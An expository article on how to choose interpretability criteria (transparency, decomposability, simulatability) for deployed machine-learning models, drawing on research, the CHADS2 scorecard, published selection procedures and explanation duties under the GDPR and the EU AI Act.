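# Choosing interpretability criteria for a deployed AI system: transparency, decomposability and simulatability

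## What transparency, decomposability and simulatability mean

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that turns inputs, such as an applicant's income and payment history, into an output, such as the probability that the applicant will default on a loan. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models in decisions about people. The people responsible for these decisions often ask that the model be "interpretable", meaning roughly that a person can understand it.

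"Interpretable" is too vague to use as a requirement. A developer who reads "the model must be interpretable" in a specification does not know what to build, and a reviewer does not know what to check. A clerk who has to recompute a disputed score, an engineer who has to find a faulty input and a risk manager who has to approve automatic retraining each need to understand something different, and a model that suits one of them may not suit the others. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes the same criticism of research papers, many of which described their models as interpretable without defining the term. It concludes that the word covers several distinct ideas and that any claim about interpretability has to start with a definition.

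Ten years later, the field still has not agreed on a definition of interpretability. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions don't explain how to test for interpretability or design for it. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, formulate the engineering problem as minimising the prediction error of a model *f*, subject to the constraint that *f* is "interpretable" for a target entity *h*. Unlike the prediction error, this constraint has no exact meaning until someone specifies who *h* is and what *h* must be able to do.

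### The families of models

Seven kinds of model recur in the debate.

- A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, a common variant, then converts the sum into a probability.
- A scorecard is a linear model with small whole-number weights, called points. A person can total them without a calculator and look up the risk in a printed table.
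- A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The answers lead to one end point, which holds the output.
- A rule list is an ordered set of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the case supplies the output.
- A generalized additive model has a curve for each input in place of a fixed weight, and sums the values of the curves. Risk can then rise with age up to sixty, for example, and level off afterwards.
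- A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds.
- A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Large ones hold billions of weights.

### Three properties and one scorecard

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean some understanding of how a model works. He applies the term to the whole model, its parts and its training procedure.

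A model is simulatable if a person can take the input data and the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability concerns the model's parts and requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a question in a decision tree might be whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly one input is associated with the outcome. Lipton warns against taking such explanations at face value, because the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

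Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians understand the error surface (the error as a function of the weights) and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data, provided no input is a linear combination of the others. Training methods for deep neural networks work very well, but according to Lipton, nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

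CHADS2, a scorecard for the risk of stroke, is small enough to try all three properties on. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, reproduce it:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 2 |

| Total points | Risk of stroke |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
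| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

A patient of 78 with hypertension and an earlier stroke has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points and a risk of 8.5%. A nurse can work this out in seconds, so the card is simulatable. It is also decomposable, because every line names a medical fact and each additional point has a similar effect, multiplying the risk by between 1.4 and 1.5. The nurse can see that the same patient without the earlier stroke would have 2 points and a risk of 4.0%.

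Nothing printed on the card settles its algorithmic transparency. A panel of experts chose the items and the points, so there is no training procedure to prove anything about. Many other scorecards come from fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights to whole numbers. When a card of that sort performs badly, Ustun and Rudin point out, its developer cannot tell whether the rounding is to blame or the restrictions on the card's form. Their own method searches among all permitted scorecards for the one that minimises

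(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢsᵢ*)) + *C₀k*

where *sᵢ* is the total for person *i*, *yᵢ* is +1 or −1 according to what happened to that person, *k* is the number of items on the card and *C₀* is a small penalty for each item. If the search runs to its end, it yields a certificate of optimality, a proof that no other permitted card has a lower value on the training data. The proof does not extend to future patients. Still, a developer with the certificate knows what the training procedure delivered, and a developer who rounded does not. Two cards could carry identical points and differ only in this.

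### How large is too large

In some models, the effort of understanding the whole model grows at a very different rate from the effort of making one prediction. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the length of a single computation. The clearest example is a decision tree. A balanced tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but any one case meets only ten of them, so a clerk could trace a single decision in about a minute even though nobody could hold the entire tree in mind. If a team requires only that a model be "simulatable", it is unclear which subtype they mean.

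Lipton admits that the length of a "reasonable time" is a matter of judgement, though he thinks human cognition is limited enough that the disagreement can span only several orders of magnitude. No family of models is therefore simulatable at every size. A linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) apply the same standard in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 contributions. They exclude rule systems with too many rules but admit a single perceptron, which is a neural network of one unit and amounts to a linear model with a cut-off.

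Using a decision tree is therefore no evidence that a system meets a requirement. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and limited their ordinary decision trees to six levels to keep them simulatable. A tree of that depth can still contain 63 questions. Whether that is few enough depends on the reader, and some papers now specify who the reader is. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) requires that a biologist be able to carry out, in reasonable time, the computations behind a prediction for a single example. This limits the length of one computation rather than the size of the whole tree. The paper separately requires each part to have a clear meaning, for instance that a split correspond to a specific sequence pattern, so that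 the biologist can compare it with known biology.

Researchers also use "simulatability" to mean how much explanations help someone predict a model's outputs, as in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). It is then a score for explanations, so even an opaque model can have explanations that score well.

### Explanations after the fact, local and global

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's output without changing the model. It may be a sentence, a saliency map (an image that highlights the regions that most influenced the output), a set of similar past cases, or a small linear model that approximates the complicated one near a single case. Lipton remarks that if people are interpretable at all, it is in this way, since we may decide by one process and explain our decisions by another.

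Explaining a model's outputs after the fact lets the developer keep its full predictive performance, but the explanations can be plausible and wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game and another was trained to produce verbal explanations resembling those of human players. That training did not tie the explanations to the actual reasons for the moves. Developers therefore need separate evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed.

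Explanations and models also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they let a person understand. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt separates global understanding of the whole model from local understanding of one output or a group of outputs. Global understanding can be holistic, where one person follows the model's entire logic, or modular, where the person understands a segment, such as the weights of a linear model. Holistic understanding matches simulatability as applied to the whole model, and modular understanding is close to decomposability.

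A saliency map is so local that, as Lipton notes, moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Local understanding doesn't require a post-hoc method, though. The ten questions that decided one case in the large tree explain that case exactly, and such an explanation may be all that someone refused a loan needs. According to the later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the applicant might want to know the reasoning to make a stronger application next time or to contest a flawed premise. Both purposes concern one decision, whereas an examiner who suspects that a lender treats a whole neighbourhood unfairly has to know how the model behaves across all applicants.

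### Whether one property brings the others with it

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three properties as nested, so requiring simulatability would also secure decomposability and algorithmic transparency. In their scheme, an algorithmically transparent model is decomposable if a person can understand every part of it without additional tools, and a decomposable model is simulatable if it is also self-contained enough for a person to think about as a whole. They classify a small decision tree as simulatable, a larger one as decomposable but not simulatable, and a still larger one with complex inputs as only algorithmically transparent. They classify tree ensembles and multi-layer neural networks as having none of the three properties.

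Lipton claims no such order, and a very small model tells against it. Suppose a vendor supplies the formula

score = 2*a* − 3*b* + 0.5*c*

and, for reasons of confidentiality, does not say what *a*, *b* and *c* are. For a case with *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 6 the score is 8 − 3 + 3 = 8. Anyone can reproduce that. Yet nobody outside the vendor can say whether the minus sign before *b* makes sense, or whether the 4 is a typing error. Lipton's definition of decomposability expressly disqualifies some models with anonymous or highly engineered inputs, while his definition of simulatability asks only that a person get through the calculation. The vendor's model is simulatable and not decomposable.

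Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could reply that the vendor's formula was never simulatable, because one of their conditions for a simulatable linear model is that humans can read its inputs. This keeps every simulatable model decomposable, but only by making decomposability part of the definition of simulatability. It also leaves no term for what a clerk can do with the formula, which is to recompute it without understanding it. Recomputing a formula and knowing what it means are different abilities. If a team tests whether staff can reproduce scores and infers that they can also recognise a wrong input, it will accept the vendor's model and discover the problem at the first complaint. It is safer to require each property by name and test it separately.

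CHADS2 seems to break the nesting at the other end, since it is simulatable and decomposable but has no training procedure to be transparent about. This dispute is mostly about what "algorithmic transparency" means. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output, and CHADS2 plainly has it in that sense. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, follow them, using the example of the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the class of the most similar stored case. Billa and colleagues also define the term by the path from input to output. Even the 2019 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues does not use the term quite consistently, since it illustrates it with the error surface of a linear model, which has to do with training.

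From here on, "algorithmic transparency" refers to the training procedure, as it does in Lipton. Simulatability and decomposability already cover the path from input to output, but a team that retrains its model every month also needs a term for what it can promise about next month's version. This definition affects how one classifies models. Billa and colleagues assign each method one main property, and they list both ordinary and optimal sparse decision trees under simulatability. Ordinary tree-building is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next question without looking ahead, and it can produce a needlessly large tree. The optimal method searches for a provably best tree. A person may find the two finished trees equally easy to follow, but only the optimal method comes with a statement of what training will produce.

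### Understanding a model and disclosing facts about it

"Transparency" has another common meaning, which causes more trouble in practice than the nesting dispute. Mittelstadt reserves "interpretability" for questions about how a model functions or how it produced an output, and uses "transparency" for questions about how people designed and tested the system and how they govern it. Below, "transparency" has Lipton's meaning, and "disclosure" means publishing information about a system's design, testing and governance.

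A system can be publicly documented without being understandable, or the reverse. A hospital might publish the sources of a neural network's training data, its error rates and the names of the people responsible for it, yet employ nobody who can follow how the network reaches any of its outputs. A bank might use a ten-line scorecard that its analysts understand completely but keep it secret from applicants. Mittelstadt's description of a black box covers both cases, because it includes models whose internals the observer cannot access and models whose internals are known but too complex to comprehend. Publishing the scorecard would let applicants understand the bank's model, but publishing every weight in the hospital's network would not help patients understand it.

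## Stating who must understand what, and for which task

Before a team decides whether it needs simulatability, decomposability, algorithmic transparency or only explanations after the fact, it has to check that somebody needs to understand the model at all. It then has to write down who that is, what this person must find out and what they will do with the answer. Teams usually start with a broad wish, such as "people must be able to trust it" or "we must be able to debug it", which is too vague to settle the choice.

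### Whether anyone needs to understand the model

Developers normally judge a model on a test set, by comparing its predictions with the real outcomes of past cases kept out of training. They don't need to understand the model to do this. According to Lipton, people demand interpretability when the test score leaves out something that matters in use. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and lawful, but a training procedure usually cannot optimise ethics or legality directly. A test score can also mislead because people react to the model. Borrowers can improve their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, even though this doesn't make them more able to repay.

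Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say interpretability is unnecessary if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system thoroughly enough in real use, to trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, the sorting of mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. Errors in collision avoidance can kill, so that system can qualify only through validation. Validation is also limited to the setting where it was done, so validating a credit model on one bank's customers does not validate it for another's.

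The exemption for low stakes is narrower in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Under this guidance, a team has less need to invest in a highly interpretable system if the model is low-stakes, is not safety-critical, does not directly affect people's lives and does not process potentially sensitive social or demographic data. A program that sorts handwritten feedback forms from employees needs far less interpretability than one that sorts risks at a security checkpoint. A lending model does not meet these conditions, and the bank may have a legal duty to give reasons however well it has validated the model.

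Even a real question about the model may be answerable without interpretability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, advise teams to show that conventional diagnostics fall short before turning to specialised methods. They cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which the model's stated confidence was a competitive alternative to dedicated explanations for people making decisions with AI help. A bank that wants to know whether its model makes more mistakes on older applicants can count the mistakes by age group, and needs to look inside the model only if it also wants to know why.

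The advice still holds for newer models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives as well as with one another. It cites AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

### From "trust" to a target use case

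Chen and colleagues use the term "target use case" for a need that is precise enough to test. They compare interpretability methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither lets the doctor "understand" the patient's health in general. "Trust" and "debugging", like "health", are too broad to be target use cases.

Lipton's discussion of trust shows that the word can mean several things. If a bank's managers want to be confident that a model predicts well, they need a good test set, and they can trust a sufficiently accurate model in this sense without anyone understanding it. If they want staff to feel at ease with the model, they can ask the staff, although Lipton notes that understanding may comfort people without serving any other purpose. If they are considering handing decisions to the model, they need to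 know which cases it gets wrong. A model that errs only where loan officers also err adds no errors, while one that errs on cases officers find easy needs supervision. The bank can check this by comparing the model's errors with the officers' errors.

Lipton's remaining meaning is confidence that the model will serve the real objective when this differs from the training objective. His example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to patrol. One may trust its accuracy and still doubt that it accounts for racial bias in its training data, or for the over-policing its own forecasts lead to. This meaning is the most likely to require examining how the model works. For the bank, a target use case might be: "Before approval, the risk manager must be able to identify every input that raises the score of applicants from some neighbourhoods over others, so that it can be removed."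 A reviewer can test whether the risk manager is able to identify these inputs.

Many researchers still skip this step. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

### Chen and colleagues' three steps

Chen and colleagues propose a workflow of defining the problem, selecting a method and evaluating it. They illustrate the workflow with a data scientist who wants to debug a model that detects objects in images. The example is hypothetical, so it provides no evidence that the workflow is effective.

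In the first step, the data scientist and the interpretability researchers decide what counts as a bug. The data scientist suspects that the model reports a tennis racket whenever an image contains a person, because the two often appear together in the training images. The team therefore narrows "debugging" to detecting spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but have nothing to do with the object itself. It then considers only pairs of objects that tend to appear together, because with few joint examples it is harder to tell whether the output depends on one of them.

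The second step is to choose a method. As an ordinary diagnostic, the team could run the model on images of rackets without players and of players without rackets. If it cannot collect enough such images, or if the results are unclear, it considers what kind of insight each family of methods provides. Chen and colleagues distinguish eight families by what the methods do and whether they do it for one case or globally. A method may score the importance of inputs, find a small change that would alter the output, approximate the model with a simpler one, or identify influential training examples.

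The team rejects approximation because a simple model of how individual pixels affect the output is unlikely to be accurate or to mean anything to a person. It develops a method that finds which image patches would have to change to flip the prediction from "tennis racket" to "no tennis racket", and displays them as a saliency map. This display adds the assumption that the patches that would have to change most are also the most important. Chen and colleagues want teams to state such assumptions openly, since people often use the output of one kind of method as if it came from another. The team picks Grad-CAM, an established method that also produces saliency maps, for comparison.

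In the third step, the team tests faithfulness and usefulness separately. To test faithfulness, it checks that each method correctly identifies the effect of the image patches, under that method's definition of "importance". A method could pass this check without helping anyone find the bug, so the team also builds some datasets in which two objects artificially occur together and others in which they do not, and trains models on them. Because it controls the data, it can verify which models have learned to rely on the irrelevant object. It scores how much each explanation highlights that object and measures how well the scores match the models' actual reliance on it. Finally, it gives data scientists explanations of several of these models and counts how often they correctly identify the faulty ones.

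Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to models that are interpretable by design. Developers of these models should say which question the design addresses. A scorecard is automatically faithful because the printed card is the model, but its usefulness has to be tested. For example, a lender that adopts a scorecard so that staff can catch mistyped incomes still has to check whether they do.

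### What experts and users say they want

Once a team has a target use case, it has to decide which qualities of an explanation matter for that use. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked two groups of people to rate twelve such qualities for up to six uses, on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important".

The first group was 35 experts on explainable AI, recruited by contacting 25 researchers and asking them to pass the survey on. Each expert considered one of five applications (personal investment, loan evaluation, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending). The 33 experts who had experience developing models rated all six uses, and the other two skipped model improvement. The second group was 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets and stood in for the end users of an investment tool. They first practised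 the twelve definitions and had to pass at least half of the exercises. They rated every use except model improvement, because few of them were likely to have experience of it.

The experts' mean ratings were:

| Quality of the explanation | Improving the model | Assessing its abilities | Deciding with its help | Adjusting how it works | Learning about the domain | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
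| Faithfulness: true to how the AI reaches its output | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.26 | 4.20 | 4.54 |
| Translucence: clear about its own limitations | 4.06 | 4.40 | 4.11 | 4.29 | 4.23 | 4.43 |
| Uncertainty: reflects how confident the AI is | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.26 | 4.31 | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| Stability: consistent for similar cases | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.83 |
| Interactivity: can answer follow-up questions | 3.33 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.31 | 3.86 | 3.89 |
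| Comprehensibility: easy to understand | 3.94 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 3.63 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Completeness: covers all components, or generalises to many outputs | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.37 |
| Actionability: helps the user decide what to do next | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.06 |
| Compactness: gives only necessary information | 3.42 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.60 | 3.03 |
| Coherence: agrees with what the user already knows | 3.18 | 3.54 | 3.17 | 3.46 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
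| Personalisation: fits the user's needs and preferences | 2.67 | 3.63 | 3.43 | 2.94 | 3.57 | 2.57 |
| Novelty: provides new or surprising information | 2.88 | 2.51 | 3.20 | 2.91 | 3.17 | 2.37 |

The largest difference relevant to choosing a model is in completeness. Experts rated it 4.37 for auditing, where it came third, and 3.11 for decision support, where it came last. An auditor has to know about everything the model uses, whereas a person deciding one case mostly needs to understand that case. The end users also rated completeness higher for auditing, but by a smaller margin (4.19 versus 3.59).

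The two groups differed more over personalisation, which end users rated 4.09 and experts 2.94 for the task of adjusting how a system works. For decision support, experts rated interactivity higher than end users did, at 4.29 against 3.81. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a system that offers the right level of detail without being asked. A team of specialists can therefore misjudge what its users want, which is a reason to ask them.

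Liao and colleagues also conclude that people will give up some faithfulness for ease of understanding when they are only assessing what a system can do. The survey gives this little support. It didn't ask anyone to choose between the two, and for that use the two groups together rated comprehensibility only slightly higher (4.24) than faithfulness (4.10). Neither group's mean rating for faithfulness fell below 4 for any use.

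The survey recorded opinions about imagined tasks, so it isn't evidence that a highly rated quality helps anyone perform better. Liao and colleagues also warn that their sample was small. They found no significant difference between the five applications, but with only about seven experts for each, they could easily have missed one. The twelve qualities don't include simulatability. Comprehensibility comes closest, but an explanation can be easy to understand without letting anyone work out the output.

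The ratings are also of limited use as weights. Liao and colleagues suggest that a team could score an explanation method on each quality, weight the scores by importance for the intended use and add them up. By their reasoning, explanations that consist of similar cases would suit decision support but not auditing. Suppose that such a method scores 0.8 out of 1 for uncertainty and comprehensibility, and 0.3 for stability and completeness. With the experts' ratings as weights, its average over these four qualities is 0.57 for decision support and 0.54 for auditing. The results hardly differ because nearly all the ratings lie between 2.5 and 4.6, and because a good score on one quality makes up for a bad score on another, even though a comprehensible but partial explanation doesn't help an auditor who needs a complete one. The survey is more useful as a checklist of qualities to discuss with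 users.

### Published selection procedures

Several organisations have published procedures for choosing an interpretable model or an explanation method. The procedures begin with different questions, and each leaves part of the choice to the team.

Under the ICO's guidance, a team first considers the domain and the possible impact on people. It then assesses the performance and interpretability of its existing technology, as a baseline, and considers its data. For social or demographic data, the team should prefer an interpretable model and avoid opaque ones. More complex models may be appropriate when biological or physical data are used to gain scientific insight or operate equipment, such as computer vision in vehicles. If a lender uses location data from phones, it must record what the data are supposed to indicate about the applicant. This in effect requires decomposability of one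 input, though the ICO does not use the word.

The procedure ends with a list of eleven "broadly interpretable" techniques, from linear regression and decision trees to nearest-neighbour methods, and a shorter list of opaque ones. The ICO adds that the interpretability of regressions and trees depends on the number of inputs. But a lender that accepts the advice to use a "fully transparent" system still has to choose among the eleven, and the guidance doesn't match them to particular readers or tasks.

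*Explaining decisions made with AI*, the guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute that includes this task, is under review because of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Its selection steps had the same wording in July 2026 as in September 2025. The ICO also consulted, until 29 May 2026, on draft guidance about automated decisions. In that draft, the ICO tells organisations not to confuse people with overly technical explanations of algorithms, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*.

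In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, a technical specification on how to match methods to the objectives of different stakeholders over a system's life. The contents of the March 2025 draft begin with ten groups of stakeholders, including users, developers, auditors, authorities and the people about whom the system makes decisions. Later headings cover what to specify about an explanation, such as its scope, completeness and depth, and the expertise of its audience. These headings are the fullest set of prompts for writing a target use case. However, the draft's introduction describes the document as a taxonomy and a non-exhaustive list of approaches, so the team still has to make the selection.

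The draft also defines simulatability as the ability of humans to apply the criteria "mentally" and obtain the output. On a strict reading, this rules out pencil and paper, which Lipton's definition allows. A team that cites the specification in a contract should state which aids the person may use.

IBM's AI Explainability 360, a free software toolkit, includes a small decision tree for choosing among its methods. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes three people at a bank using it. The first question is whether the explanation should be static or interactive (the person can ask for more). Further questions are whether to explain the data or the model, whether to explain one output or the model's overall behaviour, and whether to use a directly interpretable model or a post-hoc method.

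Arya and colleagues' tree leads a loan officer who wants to check an approval to a method that finds similar applicants. It leads a rejected applicant to a method that shows which features would have to differ, and an executive who wants assurance about the whole model to a simpler model that approximates it. These recommendations are specific, but Arya and colleagues assume from the start that the bank wants to keep its complex existing process, and all three people are led to post-hoc explanations. The tree does have a branch for directly interpretable models, but it doesn't separate a model that a person can recompute from one whose parts a person can understand. It also has no question about the person's task, so somebody, usually a data scientist, has to translate the task into answers before using the tree.

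The checklist by Orgad and colleagues starts with the problem to solve, then covers the audience and the decisions the findings should enable. It comes closest of these procedures to specifying a target use case, and it also calls for tests in realistic settings. However, it is a standard for research on neural networks, so it helps a team judge whether an explanation is useful, but not whether to use a neural network.

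### From audience and task to property

Since none of these procedures ends with one of the three properties, the team has to derive the property from the target use case. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes knowing what an output means for a decision from knowing how the system produced it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the driver needs to know to take the car to a mechanic, who needs to know that the car's program detected an irregular fuel flow. A job title is not enough to determine which property is needed, because people with the same job can have different tasks. A nurse who only reads a risk off a screen is like the driver and may not need any of the three properties, but a nurse who has to calculate the risk during a computer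 failure needs a simulatable model.

The table below applies the definitions of the three properties to five common tasks. It is a synthesis, not a published or tested scheme.

| Who, and for which task | What the task calls for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside user who must calculate or check a score by hand | Simulatability of a single computation | The person has to complete every step in the time available |
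| Developer who must find a faulty input or an implausible effect | Decomposability | The developer can take the model apart and examine one piece at a time, but each piece must mean something |
| Auditor who must establish how the model treats everyone | Decomposability of the whole model, and simulatability of the whole if it is small enough | Explanations of sampled cases can miss an effect that appears elsewhere |
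| Affected person who wants to contest a decision or change the next one | A faithful account of one decision in terms the person understands, either traced through the model or produced post hoc | The person has no need to follow decisions about others |
| Team that retrains the model regularly | Algorithmic transparency | The team has to know what training will deliver before it sees the new model |

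One system often has to serve several of these people, and their requirements can conflict, so the team should write a separate target use case for each. For the bedside user, it might read: "A ward nurse can work out the score from the patient's chart in under a minute, without a computer, and gets the correct total in at least 19 cases out of 20." The ward would have to set its own time limit and error rate.

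## What laws and supervisors ask for

The law can require a team to consider people it left out of its target use case. When a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, the applicant may have a right to an explanation, the vendor may have to provide a system whose output the bank's staff can interpret, and a supervisor may want to see how the bank checked the model. None of the duties discussed below requires simulatability by name. Most require an accurate explanation of an individual decision, or documents about the system, and let the organisation choose the model.

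### Formulas and explanations under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

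The leading case on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

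An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation against other cases. The first four items would have made the score simulatable for CK if she could do the arithmetic, though the expert did not use that term.

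The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The agency could not use complexity as an excuse, because the person must be able to understand which of their data went into the calculation, however complicated it is.

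The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. If the agency did not weight the data equally, a clear explanation saying that it did would be useless to CK. The Court held that the agency must explain how it arrived at the result it used, including why that result differed from the one it sent her.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant with an income of €24,000. The lender reruns the model with higher incomes, leaves everything else unchanged and finds that it approves the application once the income reaches €27,000. The lender can do this even with an opaque model, because it only has to observe the outputs. But the Court left the assessment to the Vienna court, so a lender can't assume that giving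 the applicant this income threshold will always be enough. The threshold alone also doesn't show the applicant which other data the model used.

Lawyers have summarised the judgment differently. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) says organisations must provide detailed information on the data and formulas, which suggests that the applicant should receive the formula. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* cites EU guidelines under which the explanation need not include the full algorithm, and adds that a formula alone would not be enough. The second reading fits the judgment better, since the Court relied on the same guidelines. However, the Court objected only to complex formulas. A scorecard with five plainly named items and the applicant's points marked on it might well be concise and intelligible, though the Court did not have to decide this.

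If an organisation believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. A lender therefore needs a plain explanation for the applicant and a full technical record that an authority could examine.

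These duties can also apply to a company that only supplies the score. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that automated credit scoring is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts. The score can therefore still fall under the rule when a bank employee makes the final decision.

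### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Under the Act, a provider develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer uses it. If a bank buys a scoring system, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Under Article 13, the provider must design a high-risk system to operate transparently enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. The article does not specify how to achieve this transparency. A bank's staff might be able to interpret a score because the model is a short scorecard, or because a post-hoc explanation accompanies each output from an opaque model. Staff also need to understand only the output, so they need not be able to recompute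 it.

Annex IV of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider's technical file to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises and the relevance of its different parameters. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs, and record any trade-offs it made in meeting the high-risk requirements. A vendor that accepts a less interpretable model to gain accuracy should therefore expect to document that decision. These requirements concern disclosure to authorities and do not require the model to be decomposable.

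These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the new dates. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

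Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

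Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to explain an individual decision rather than the whole model. A bank that buys a scoring system therefore has to get enough information from the vendor to explain its own refusals. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision, so the bank must also be able to explain how its staff used the score, which no analysis of the model can show.

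In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that Article 86 is deliberately wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. In their view, it covers any use of an output that is by its nature capable of significantly influencing the decision, even if a person decides. They concede that the *SCHUFA* judgment removed much of the need for a separate right. The difference matters most for a bank whose loan officers really review each case, because it may fall outside Article 22 and still owe an explanation under Article 86.

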